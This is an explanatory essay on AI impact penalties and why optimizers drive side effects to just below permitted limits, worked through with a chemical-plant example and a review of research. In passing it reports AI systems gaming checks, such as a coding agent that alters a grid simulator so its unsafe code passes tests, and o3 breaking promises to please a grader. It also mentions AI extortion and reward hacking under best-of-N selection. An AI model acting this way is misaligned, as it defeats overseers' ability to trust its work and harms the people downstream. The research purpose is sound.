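# Optimization pressure toward side effects just below a catastrophe threshold

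## Impact penalties and the worry about harm just under the limit

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's task score, and it grows with how much the system's plan would change the world. AI safety researchers began working on such penalties in the mid-2010s to keep a powerful system from causing a catastrophe even if its designers had given it a poor goal. The penalty must allow some change, because a system can't do useful work without changing something. But an optimizer, meaning a system that searches for the plan with the highest score, gains nothing by avoiding tolerated damage that helps with the task. A strong optimizer may therefore cause about as much harm as its designers allow, stopping just short of the point where they expect catastrophe to begin.

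### Side effects and how to measure them

A side effect is a change to the world that nobody asked for when setting the task. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage in advance. Amodei and colleagues warn that a system rewarded only for its task might cause a major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on that task. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the room may already be the way people want it, and a disruption moves it away from that state.

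An impact measure is meant to replace the list with a single number for how much a plan changes the world, or other people's options in it, compared with doing nothing.

"Doing nothing" must be defined carefully. If the designer measures impact as distance from the starting state, then a ticking clock and everything other people do count as impact, and the robot has a reason to stop them. It is better to compare against the world in which the robot stands still, although standing still can do harm if the robot is carrying something heavy. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare against a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. They suggest describing both worlds by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could gain great power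 without disturbing at least some of these quantities.

### A penalty or a budget

With a measure in hand, designers can make impact expensive, or they can cap it. Armstrong and Levinstein make it expensive. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR

where u is how well the AI does its task, R is the measured impact and μ is the penalty weight, the factor that sets how much task score one unit of impact costs. They put an upper bound on u and none on R, so that the AI cannot accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous gain on the task. The cap appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a limited "budget" of impact. The AI may then choose any plan whose measured impact stays within a fixed limit, and inside the limit only the task score matters.

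A penalty lowers a plan's score for even a small side effect, whereas a budget leaves the score unchanged until impact exceeds the limit. But if u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has no impact, the penalty also imposes a hard limit, at R = 1/μ. Any plan with more impact than that scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing, so the AI will never choose it.

Much of the later debate concerns one particular measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alex Turner of Oregon State University devised. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) he described its starting point as a partial goal, such as crossing a room, with nothing in it about breaking things. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, score an action a in a situation s as

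AUP score(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here r is the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing, Qᵢ is the best result the agent could still achieve on some other goal i, and λ is the penalty weight. The penalty is proportional to how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues tried this in small grid worlds where reaching a goal square earned a reward of 1. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the square. Reaching it ends the episode, and with it the agent's ability to achieve every other goal, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and finishing the task is worth 1 − λ, which is negative. When λ was too small, side effects returned in a world where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner. The experimenters found a useful range in between by trying values. Overman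 and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, count the lack of a principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety among AUP's weaknesses.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that searching for the right weight, μ, could be dangerous. A cautious designer might start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it in small steps until the AI does something useful. But after a million steps in which the AI still does nothing, the next step could skip the safe range entirely and land in the dangerous one.

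According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation rather than using impact penalties, for instance by letting an agent act on emulated tools instead of real ones. Some also add guards that operate while the agent runs. Progent, for example, grants each tool call only the privileges it needs, which is more like a cap than a penalty.

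### Why designers aim only at catastrophe

The limit is the level of measured impact that the designer permits, and the catastrophe threshold is the level at which catastrophe begins. Designers choose the limit but can only estimate the threshold. The margin is the gap between the limit and their best estimate of the threshold. Armstrong and Levinstein draw the permitted region as a box in a space of many dimensions. Much depends on whether this box lies wholly inside the safe zone, as they say it "hopefully" does.

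Lowering the limit to rule out everyday harm, meaning damage that falls short of catastrophe, is difficult because it requires separating harmful effects from harmless ones. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that people want low *negative* impact, and that nobody can define "negative" ahead of time. The size of an effect is a poor guide. In one of their examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter changes sides, and a very close election goes the other way. The consequences are large, but they would not call the breakfast a high-impact act, because many other small events could have changed the result of so close a race. Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on impact measures of her own, discussed a similar problem in another episode of AXRP (2021). An ordinary action may alter the weather a year from now, and nobody would hold that against an AI. Her interviewer,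 Daniel Filan, asked how this differs from deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city, other than that people care about the city. Krakovna answered that it is probably impossible to construct a useful measure that ignores human values.

Catastrophes look easier to measure than minor side effects. Turner argued in 2018 that real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve almost every kind of goal, whereas a broken vase mostly affects goals that involve vases. An impact measure could therefore detect catastrophes without any information about which goals people hold. He also wanted to leave values out because impact measures are most useful if attempts to teach an AI human values fail, and a measure that relied on the same teaching would fail too.

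Even this narrower aim may be too ambitious. In a 2019 discussion that Turner opened, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one participant feared that a measure with no human values in it would mostly register things like the positions of air molecules. Blurring the AI's perception would filter out the molecules but might also hide a poisonous gas. The same discussion quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought it hard for any impact measure to be objective, rule out every catastrophe and leave the AI able to do useful things, all at once. Turner later called those three demands about right and stopped using a longer list of his own. A designer who leaves everyday harm out of the measure is therefore not necessarily careless, since nobody knows how to specify it.

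### Small bad things instead of big ones

Turner wrote in 2018 that, given a safe impact measure, even very intelligent AI systems with the wrong goals would do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". That would be much better, but the phrase doesn't specify how many small bad things the systems would do, or how close to big those things could be.

His design at the time had a partial answer to each. He proposed to express the budget as N times the impact of a tiny reference act, the manufacture of one paperclip. Penalties would add up over a whole plan and carry over from past actions, within a period that he suggested might last a hundred years, so many small effects would draw on a single budget. He wanted to start with a very low N and raise it until the AI became useful, but he admitted that nobody would know what new plans each increase made possible before trying it. He also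 noted that an AI with vastly more computing power would have roughly the same budget but might make several times as many paperclips with it. Greater skill helps an AI find the most productive way to use its budget.

A designer permits every plan whose measured impact is at most L, and the AI picks the one with the highest task score, without considering everyday harm. If plans with more harm keep scoring better all the way up to L, the AI will choose a plan at L. It then routinely operates at the limit the designer meant as the worst tolerable case. If the designer also overestimated the catastrophe threshold, the AI is operating where that error matters most.

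### Dai and Turner on harm that people can recover from

The computer engineer Wei Dai pressed Turner on this in 2018 and 2019. The argument grew out of a hypothetical example. If people had valued human superiority at the board game Go above everything else, then AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe that no value-free measure would have detected. Turner replied that human goals are not like this, because one defeat does not ruin anything forever. He thought the measure works if people can recover from the bad things an AI does.

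Dai offered a goal that does have this form, which is never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. He added that an AI might threaten people with such suffering to get its way, and that a threat need not change much in the physical world. Turner thought AUP would discourage extortion because extortion gives the AI power and makes people more likely to switch the AI off, and both count as impact. He set simulated suffering aside as a separate problem. He considered temporary harms secondary, and thought it would be a bonus if an impact measure happened to prevent them. Dai did not see why they were secondary, since people usually present impact measures as a way to avoid side effects, and temporary harms are side effects too.

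In the 2019 discussion, Dai also argued that the goal had quietly shifted with AUP from avoiding negative side effects to avoiding only catastrophic ones. He thought an AI that was safe only in this weaker sense would be unfit for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget or helping someone get ahead in life. People would have to reserve it for work that reduces risks to humanity's survival, where some lesser damage might be acceptable.

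Turner's position is stronger than it may sound. *Conservative Agency* treats the design of an AI as a repeated game in which designers set a reward, see what the agent does and correct the reward. The worst mistake in this game is one that makes correction pointless, so a measure that prevents it is worth having even if the agent still breaks some vases. Turner also expected an AUP agent to avoid breaking even a vase that its owner could easily replace, because the slight penalty for breaking it would give the agent a reason to go around.

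That last reply works only if the agent loses nothing by going around the vase. If the detour loses it more reward than the slight penalty for breaking the vase, it will break the vase, and under a budget that doesn't penalize small impacts, it will do so for any gain at all. "Recoverable" also doesn't specify who recovers. A factory town can keep all its long-run options open while some of its residents fall ill. Dai seems right that a firm choosing an AI to design widgets would want to know about the illness, and that a measure built for catastrophe will not reveal it.

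Dai's conclusion is less secure, and he offered his doubts about impact measures as an intuition. Whether a catastrophe-only safeguard makes an AI unfit for ordinary work depends on how often causing harm helps with that work, and neither man tried to estimate this. To some extent they were also judging the tool by different purposes. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests that some criticism of impact measures faults them for failing to do things they weren't designed to do. This applies only partly to Dai, who described AUP's purpose accurately but thought it was too narrow.

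### When the measure itself gives way

Dai and Turner mostly argued as if measured impact were the same thing as real impact. Under optimization the two can part. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four kinds:

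- Regressional: whoever selects the highest values of a noisy proxy also selects for noise, so the winners turn out worse than they measured.
- Extremal: selection leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.
- Causal: acting on the world alters the relationship, as when a builder crowds a windy site with windmills and so slows the wind.
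- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

A limit on measured impact is exposed to all of these. If the measure understates the impact of some plans, those plans allow more progress on the task under the same limit, so an optimizer will tend to find them.

### A plant that releases waste

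A simple example keeps the two troubles apart. An AI runs a chemical plant and decides how many tonnes of waste, x, to release. Releasing more lets the plant run faster, with diminishing returns, and the task benefit is

12x − 0.05x²

Catastrophe begins at x = 100, when the river that supplies the region can no longer recover. Below that, each tonne does 8 units of everyday harm to the people downstream, measured on the same scale as the benefit. The AI does not count this harm. The impact measure is the exact number of tonnes, so nothing that goes wrong in this example is due to measurement error.

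After x tonnes have been released, one more tonne adds 12 − 0.1x to the task benefit. This stays positive until x = 120, so an AI with no limit releases 120 tonnes and causes the catastrophe. If it counted the everyday harm, one more tonne would be worth only 4 − 0.1x, and the best choice would be 40 tonnes.

| Tonnes released | Task benefit | Everyday harm | Benefit minus everyday harm |
|---|---|---|---|
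| 40 | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| 80 | 640 | 640 | 0 |
| 90 | 675 | 720 | −45 |
| 100 | 700 | 800 | −100 |
| 120 | 720 | 960 | −240 |

The last two rows leave out the cost of the catastrophe itself. If the AI went from 100 tonnes to 120, it would ruin the river and raise the task benefit by less than 3 percent. This gain is an example of the "tiny advantage" that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes.

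Because of the same flatness near the top, a cap of 90 tonnes prevents the catastrophe while giving up only 45 of the 720 units that the AI could otherwise earn. But an AI that goes to its limit will release all 90 tonnes, which does so much harm that everyone together would be better off if the plant had never opened.

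## When an optimizer goes to the limit and when it stops short

A strong optimizer uses all the impact it is allowed if every lower limit would reduce the best score it can get. Suppose an AI chooses the plan with the highest task score among those whose measured impact is at most L. If that plan had an impact K below L, the AI could also choose it under a limit of K, so lowering the limit to K would not reduce the best score. This contradicts the assumption that every lower limit does, so the plan's impact must be exactly L.

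The proof does not require the AI to have any interest in harm. It holds however little the last unit of impact adds to the score, as long as it adds something.

In the chemical plant, the benefit of releasing one more tonne, 12 − 0.1x, is still 3 at 90 tonnes, so the AI releases 90 tonnes if that is the limit. When returns diminish steadily, as they do here, a designer can also check what the AI would do with no limit. It would release 120 tonnes, so any limit below 120 is binding, meaning that it changes what the AI does. If a benefit curve has several peaks, it may be rising at the limit even though an earlier peak is higher, and the AI would then stop at the earlier peak.

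### The price of one more tonne

Optimization theory attaches a number to the limit, called the multiplier. Write B(x) for the task benefit, B′(x) for the benefit of a little more waste, and p for the multiplier. If the AI releases anything at all, the best permitted release satisfies

B′(x) = p,  x ≤ L,  p ≥ 0,  p × (L − x) = 0

The last condition is called complementary slackness. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either the AI uses the whole limit or the multiplier is zero. An AI that stops short of the limit would gain nothing from a looser limit.

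The multiplier is about how much the task benefit would rise if the limit were one tonne higher. With a limit of 90 tonnes, the multiplier is 3, and raising the limit to 91 increases the task benefit by 2.95, from 675 to 677.95. With a limit of 119 tonnes, the multiplier is only 0.1, but the AI still releases all 119 tonnes. A small multiplier therefore doesn't indicate that the AI will stop short of the limit.

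Comparing the multiplier with the everyday harm of a tonne, which is 8, also shows how far to lower the limit. Lowering it from 90 to 89 loses about 3 units on the task and spares the people downstream 8 units of harm. Each further cut is worth making until the multiplier rises to 8, at a limit of 40. A designer can often estimate the multiplier by running the AI in simulation under two slightly different limits. The harm is harder to estimate, but even a rough figure would show that 90 is far too loose.

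### A limit can prevent catastrophe and still leave people worse off

The net value of releasing x tonnes is 4x − 0.05x², which peaks at +80 for 40 tonnes and falls back to zero at 80. At its limit of 90 tonnes, the plant is worth −45, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Any limit between 80 and 100 tonnes thus saves the river but leaves people worse off than if nobody had switched the AI on. Having no limit would be worse, with a loss of 240 plus whatever the river was worth.

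Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also draw the line at zero in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They define the baseline value as the value people would get if no agent were deployed, and they call performance below it detrimental. Theorists more often measure how far performance falls short of the best achievable, which can't distinguish help from damage. In the plant, results of +40 and −45 fall short of the best by 40 and 125, but only the second is worse than deploying no agent.

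A detrimental outcome is not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that breaks a vase also falls below the baseline. To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They grade a catastrophe by how far performance falls from the baseline toward that point, which they interpret as how much of the benefit of past human activity the agent undoes. The plant running at its limit undoes a little of that benefit every day, as the designer's limit permits.

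### When the task runs out

The pressure disappears if the task benefit peaks before the AI reaches the limit. Suppose the plant has fewer customers and the task benefit is 6x − 0.05x², which peaks at 60 tonnes. The AI then stops at 60 even if the limit is 90, and the multiplier is zero. If the designer has overestimated the catastrophe threshold by 30 tonnes, the river still survives.

An AI that stops well short of its limit shows only that its task is easy to satisfy. At this plant, releasing sixty tonnes brings a task benefit of 180 but does 480 units of everyday harm to people downstream, for a net value of −300, much worse than the busier plant's −45. Even the first tonne brings a benefit of 6 and does 8 units of harm, so this plant should release nothing.

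The peak also has to be in the score the AI maximizes. If the score counts the probability of filling an order, the AI may make spare batches to raise that probability from 99 percent to 99.9 percent, and the benefit keeps rising after customers have all they need.

### When harm doesn't help

An AI also has no reason to go to the limit if harm and task benefit are unrelated. Suppose a filter could catch all of the plant's waste without slowing production or costing anything. The AI would be indifferent between releasing nothing and releasing 90 tonnes, and the outcome would depend on how it breaks ties. But if running the filter costs even a hundredth of a unit per tonne, the AI leaves it off until it has released 90 tonnes. Since avoiding harm usually takes some money, time or attention, exact independence must be rare. An AI stops short of the limit more dependably when harm gets in the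 way of the task, as when a spill would stop production.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer some evidence on how often pursuing one goal damages another. They describe an agent's behavior by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible behaviors then form a solid with flat sides, and expected reward rises steadily in one direction across it. An agent that climbs in the direction of an imperfect reward soon meets a side and continues along it. Each time it meets another side it has to turn, and after some turn it may begin to lose true reward. (If a designer also caps expected impact, the cap slices the solid with one more flat side, and the climb ends there whenever the highest corner lies beyond the cut.)

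Researchers tested this in small artificial worlds, using pairs of randomly drawn rewards that they blended to vary how much the two differed. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, and the fall was less likely when the two rewards were more similar. That percentage may not apply to cases like a factory that saves money by polluting, because the rewards there aren't random.

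### Turner's hope for a gap

An optimizer also stops short in a third case, when no plans exist between the useful ones and the catastrophic ones. Suppose every useful plan has an impact of 20 or less and the next plan up is a catastrophe with an impact of 120. A designer who sets the limit at 90 gets a plan with an impact of 20, because raising the limit from 20 to 90 adds no plans for the AI to choose from. The plant example has no such gap, since the AI can release any amount.

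Turner hoped that an impact measure based on power, meaning the general ability to achieve goals, would create one. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), he proposed that goals out of line with human ones tend to make catastrophic plans optimal because gaining power helps with almost any goal.

He starts from his earlier view that real catastrophes, such as an asteroid strike, destroy the ability to achieve almost any goal. People who keep their resources, time and competence can rebuild most of what they care about. An AI would realistically take these away only to become better able to achieve its own goal. If designers penalize gains in power, the AI loses its reason to cause a catastrophe. It might still make more paperclips by improving its production process, but it would not copy itself or build factories everywhere. Useful plans would need little power and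 catastrophes would need a lot, so designers could set the limit anywhere in the wide gap between the two.

Turner included the words "tend to" in the conjecture to allow for exceptions. These include the goal of causing harm for its own sake, and accidents, such as an AI mismanaging a power grid and setting off a nuclear war. He also left out the combined effects of many AI systems that different people deploy.

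The step about motive looks weakest, because an AI can ruin something as a by-product without gaining any power from it, as the plant does when it goes from 100 tonnes to 120. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. It creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout while pursuing only that reward.

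Turner could answer that a regional disaster is not a catastrophe in his sense, which concerns humanity's long-run prospects. He gave a similar answer to a reader who described a health assistant whose objective scored highest if the patient died, because a dead patient can't fall ill. He agreed that an agent might still do this kind of harm. On that reading, the conjecture doesn't rule out everyday harm, because the gap it describes separates useful plans only from the very worst ones.

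Even that gap may be closer to a steepening slope. Turner guessed that an AI could go from 50 to 90 percent of its greatest possible ability by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 90 to 99 percent would probably mean taking power away from people. People can lose power in small amounts, and if plans exist for taking each amount, an optimizer with a limit somewhere on the slope will go all the way to that limit.

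The limit also has to apply to every outcome. If it applies to average impact instead, then in the example with plans at 20 and 120, the AI can choose at random, carrying out the catastrophic plan with probability 0.7 and the useful one with probability 0.3. The average impact is exactly 90, so a limit that seemed to exclude the catastrophe permits a 70 percent chance of it.

### Systems that do not maximize

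All of this assumes an AI that searches for the highest score. In 2022 Turner argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, doesn't generally produce one. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If people reward an AI for putting trash in a can, it learns to notice trash and put it away, and it need not care about the reward. Selecting for high reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. He pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about many other things.

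On this view, an AI that learned to run the plant might release 70 tonnes simply because 70 was usual during its training, even if it could have worked out that 90 would score better. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its use of them by inferring the capabilities from subtasks and then measuring how far the model uses them in a larger task.

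If Turner is right, the boundary result doesn't predict what such a system will do. But his objection also weakens the case for an impact penalty as a safeguard, because a system that doesn't pursue its training score doesn't pursue that score minus a penalty either. Habits that kept it at 70 tonnes in training might take it past 100 in unfamiliar conditions. Turner accepted that this applies to his own work, and added a warning to his posts on impact that it is a misconception to treat reward as a statement of the AI's goal.

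Writers disagree about how far the objection applies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and this disagreement prompted the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner had restricted his claim to training methods that adjust a system's behavior directly, without planning. He suspected that the most important factor is how much of its computation a system uses for search while it runs.

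### Search on top of a trained system

Designers often add that search themselves. In best-of-N selection, a model proposes N candidates, a scorer rates them, and the system uses the highest-rated one. The resulting system is a maximizer even if the model has no goal.

In the plant example, suppose a model proposes N releases at random, with every amount from 0 to 90 tonnes equally likely, and the system picks the one with the highest task benefit. Benefit rises all the way to 90 tonnes, so the system always picks the largest release, which averages 90 × N/(N + 1) tonnes.

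| Candidates | Average release (tonnes) | Average benefit minus everyday harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +45 |
| 2 | 60 | +37.5 |
| 7 | 78.75 | 0 |
| 75 | 88.8 | −39 |

No candidate breaks the limit. With seven candidates the plant produces no net benefit, and with 75 its result is nearly back to that of a perfect optimizer.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a similar arrangement on simulated robots. One of their selection rules discards every action that a simulator predicts will break a safety constraint, such as avoiding a person's hand, and then picks the remaining action with the most task progress. They added errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects. At the same saved decision points, the rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with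 75. The extra candidates included more unsafe actions that the simulator predicted to be safe and that scored well.

Overall, more selection made these robots slightly safer. Across all 60 test cases, with a softer rule that traded safety against progress, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3 percent to 9.1 percent. With an error-free simulator, the share fell to 4.5 percent, so the simulator's errors canceled most of the gain.

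Other results are more reassuring about scoring errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection strengthens, including steady improvement and a rise followed by a fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the rise and fall on school mathematics problems. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), Gui, Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the scorer's largest errors, because with 64 candidates about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of scores. More candidates keep helping if errors are independent of true quality and follow a bell curve, but quality eventually drops back to that of a random pick if very large errors are common enough. On real sets of candidates, they found such failures only rarely, and only in code generation. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026),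 a model selected each step of an agent's work. A judge found cheating in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and it was no more frequent with selection than without.

These findings concern whether a measure stays reliable under selection. They don't remove the pressure shown in the table, where the scorer rates the task perfectly and the limit is exact. The plant gets worse because the score leaves out everyday harm, and a better scorer of the same task would only help the optimizer find the 90-tonne plan sooner.

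The middle of the table is also a reason not to give up on imperfect objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove that a very capable optimizer of a fixed, outcome-based objective falls below a safety threshold unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The basic proof unrealistically assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but they argue that the difficulty remains under somewhat more general assumptions. They also prove that an objective with very little information can beat inaction if designers keep the agent close enough to uninformed behavior. In the plant example, choosing one candidate at random is uninformed behavior, and it is worth +45.

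### Planning and heavy training

A planner repeats the search at every step. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested simulated robots that sampled 256 sequences of actions, rated them with a scorer trained on human preferences, and moved according to a weighted average that favored the best ratings. Each search started from a policy that copied successful behavior. That policy opened a drawer in all 10 runs, but when the planner searched hard using a scorer trained on one person's labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Across their tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76 percent, although the scorers agreed with 75 to 97 percent of the labels held back for checking.

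Their proof uses multipliers of the kind described above, here attached to the rule that no plan can have a negative weight. It yields a guarantee for the planner:

guaranteed gain = gain according to the scorer − σ × s

Here σ is how much the scorer's errors vary across the sampled plans, and s is how far the planner moves from weighting those plans equally. With no search, s is zero. When the planner picks the best of 256 plans, s is about 16, so the planner has to subtract about 16 times the typical error. Once the errors vary as much as the ratings do, no amount of search can guarantee a gain.

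Planning and selection get around Turner's objection by adding a maximizer from outside the model, but heavy training may also create something like one inside it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. These taught one copy that the program grading its work rewards honesty while the company's leadership prefers finishing the task, and taught the other copy the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that required breaking a promise to finish.

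An early version of o3 broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. More training had made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied.

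This differs slightly from what Turner denied, because a model might try to satisfy a grader for the sake of some other goal. He also now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. The motive makes little difference in the plant example, because an AI that does whatever it believes its grader rewards will release 90 tonnes if it believes the grader counts output and ignores waste up to the limit.

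## Choosing the shape of the penalty

Designers who use an impact penalty have to decide how it grows with impact, and its shape determines where the AI stops. In the chemical plant, the AI maximizes

B(x) − P(x)

where B(x) is the task benefit of releasing x tonnes of waste and P(x) is the penalty. When returns diminish, the AI keeps releasing waste as long as one more tonne adds more benefit than penalty. Most proposals use one of five shapes or a mixture of them.

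| Shape | Penalty P(x) | Penalty on one more tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at L | 0 up to L, infinite above it | 0, then infinite |
| Dead zone up to D, then a charge | c × max(0, x − D) | 0, then c |
| Constant charge | c × x | c |
| Quadratic charge | k × x² | 2k × x |
| Barrier at T | −w × ln(T − x), infinite from T upward | w / (T − x) |

The hard limit, or cap, is the impact budget described earlier. A dead zone puts into a formula the idea that small side effects don't matter. The constant charge is the usual choice in research. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, find it in AUP and in several methods that penalize an agent for losing the ability to reach other states. A quadratic charge makes each tonne more expensive than the last. The barrier grows without bound as the release approaches T. (Its formula can give negative numbers at low releases, but only the differences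 between plans affect what the AI chooses.)

A quadratic penalty on tonnes is the same as a constant penalty per unit of a measure that grows with the square of tonnes. A designer who picks a constant penalty per unit therefore still needs to know how measured impact grows with real damage.

### How the releases spread out

Seeing whether the AI's choices pile up requires a range of tasks. Let the task benefit be ax − 0.05x², where a is equally likely to take any value between 6 and 14. (The original plant has a = 12.) With no penalty, the AI releases 10a tonnes, or between 60 and 140, and ruins the river in half of the tasks.

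| Penalty | Range of releases (tonnes) | Tasks at a single level | Average benefit minus everyday harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at 90 | 60 to 90 | 62.5% at 90 | −174 |
| Dead zone up to 60, then a charge of 6 | 60 to 80 | 75% at 60 | −63 |
| Constant charge of 6 | 0 to 80 | none | +27 |
| Quadratic charge of 0.05x² | 30 to 70 | none | −5 |
| Barrier −100 × ln(100 − x) | 43 to 83 | none | −68 |

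Under the dead zone, the AI uses all 60 free tonnes in every task. It releases more only if the next tonne brings more than 6 units of benefit, which requires a to be above 12, so it stops at exactly 60 tonnes in three quarters of the tasks. If the designer keeps the charge but removes the dead zone, the AI releases 10(a − 6) tonnes, and the releases spread evenly from 0 to 80. It releases just as much as before in the quarter of tasks with a above 12, and less in all the others.

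A pile-up also means that one mistake about the threshold affects many tasks at once. If the river actually failed at 55 tonnes, the AI would ruin it in every task when the penalty has a dead zone, but in only 31 percent of tasks when the same penalty applies from the first tonne.

Economists know this pattern from pollution charges that rise in steps. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) shows that a firm emits exactly up to a step whenever one more tonne is worth more to it than the lower price but less than the higher one. A dead zone is a step whose lower price is zero. In the plant, the share of tasks that land exactly at the step is the step's height divided by 8, the width of the range of a. A charge of 3 up to 60 tonnes and 6 beyond would halve that share to 37.5 percent.

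Smaller steps in the penalty cause less bunching just below each step, and a penalty that rises continuously causes none. Kennedy and colleagues prove that the best number of steps is infinite if the regulator's uncertainty about firms' costs has a uniform distribution, and they suspect this holds more generally.

The last column of the table depends on how strict each penalty is as well as its shape. With a hard limit at 20 tonnes, every task would release 20 tonnes, and the average value would still be +20. The quadratic penalty spreads the releases smoothly but loses value on average because it is too low for the first tonnes. The penalty on the tenth tonne is only about 1, but that tonne does 8 units of harm.

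### Charging from the first tonne

A charge can also lead the AI to prevent side effects that are easy to avoid, as in the earlier filter example. The filter could catch all of the plant's waste for a hundredth of a unit per tonne, but under a hard limit the AI left it off until it had released 90 tonnes. With a constant charge of 8, the AI uses the filter from the first tonne, so it can run the plant at full speed, earn almost the full 720 units and release nothing. With a dead zone up to 60, it would release 60 tonnes before using the filter.

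*Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* (Christiansen and Smith, 2013) finds the same incentive in a model of firms that choose their equipment before they know their product's price. Each firm invests in cleaner technology until preventing another unit of emissions would cost as much as the tax on it. A limit that a firm expects to stay under gives it no such reason to invest.

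A high enough charge also rules out plans that leave people worse off than doing nothing. If doing nothing scores zero, the AI releases x tonnes only if the task benefit is at least cx. When c is 8 or more, cx is at least as large as the everyday harm, so the benefit is too, short of catastrophe. No hard limit above zero guarantees this. In a task with a = 6, even the first tonne does more harm than good, but under a hard limit the AI still releases it because it carries no penalty.

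The promise holds only if the score fairly measures what people gain, in the same units as the harm. If the plant makes something nobody wants and the score counts only output, the AI will accept the charge and pollute without benefiting anyone.

### Making the optimizer stronger

Now let the AI get better at its work, so that a given release brings s times as much task score. It then maximizes

s × (12x − 0.05x²) − P(x)

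Dividing the whole expression by s doesn't change which release is best. An AI that is twice as productive therefore behaves exactly like the original AI with half the penalty.

| Penalty | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Dead zone up to 60, then a charge of 6 | 60 | 90 | 105 | 114 |
| Constant charge of 8 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 112 |
| Quadratic charge of 0.05x² | 60 | 80 | 96 | 109 |
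| Barrier −100 × ln(100 − x) | 77 | 86 | 91 | 96 |

With the constant charge, the AI releases 120 − 80/s tonnes. This starts at the ideal 40 tonnes, rises as the AI grows stronger, and reaches the catastrophe threshold at s = 4. The quadratic charge hardly does better, although it penalizes each additional tonne more than the last. The AI releases 120s/(s + 1) tonnes and reaches the threshold at s = 5. Under both penalties, a strong enough AI releases close to 120 tonnes, the amount it would release with no penalty.

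The barrier never lets the AI cross the estimated threshold, but the AI's distance from it shrinks from about 23 tonnes at s = 1 to about 4 at s = 10 and half a tonne at s = 100. When s is large, the distance is roughly 50/s, so the barrier becomes a hard limit with almost no margin. If the designer had overestimated the threshold by 5 tonnes, the AI would already have ruined the river at s = 10.

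The pile-up also returns as s grows. With the barrier, the half of tasks with a above 10 release between 68 and 83 tonnes at s = 1, but between 96 and 100 at s = 100. A smooth penalty prevents a pile-up only while it strengthens along with the optimizer. To match the optimizer exactly, a designer would have to multiply the penalty by s too, which requires knowing how much stronger the AI has become.

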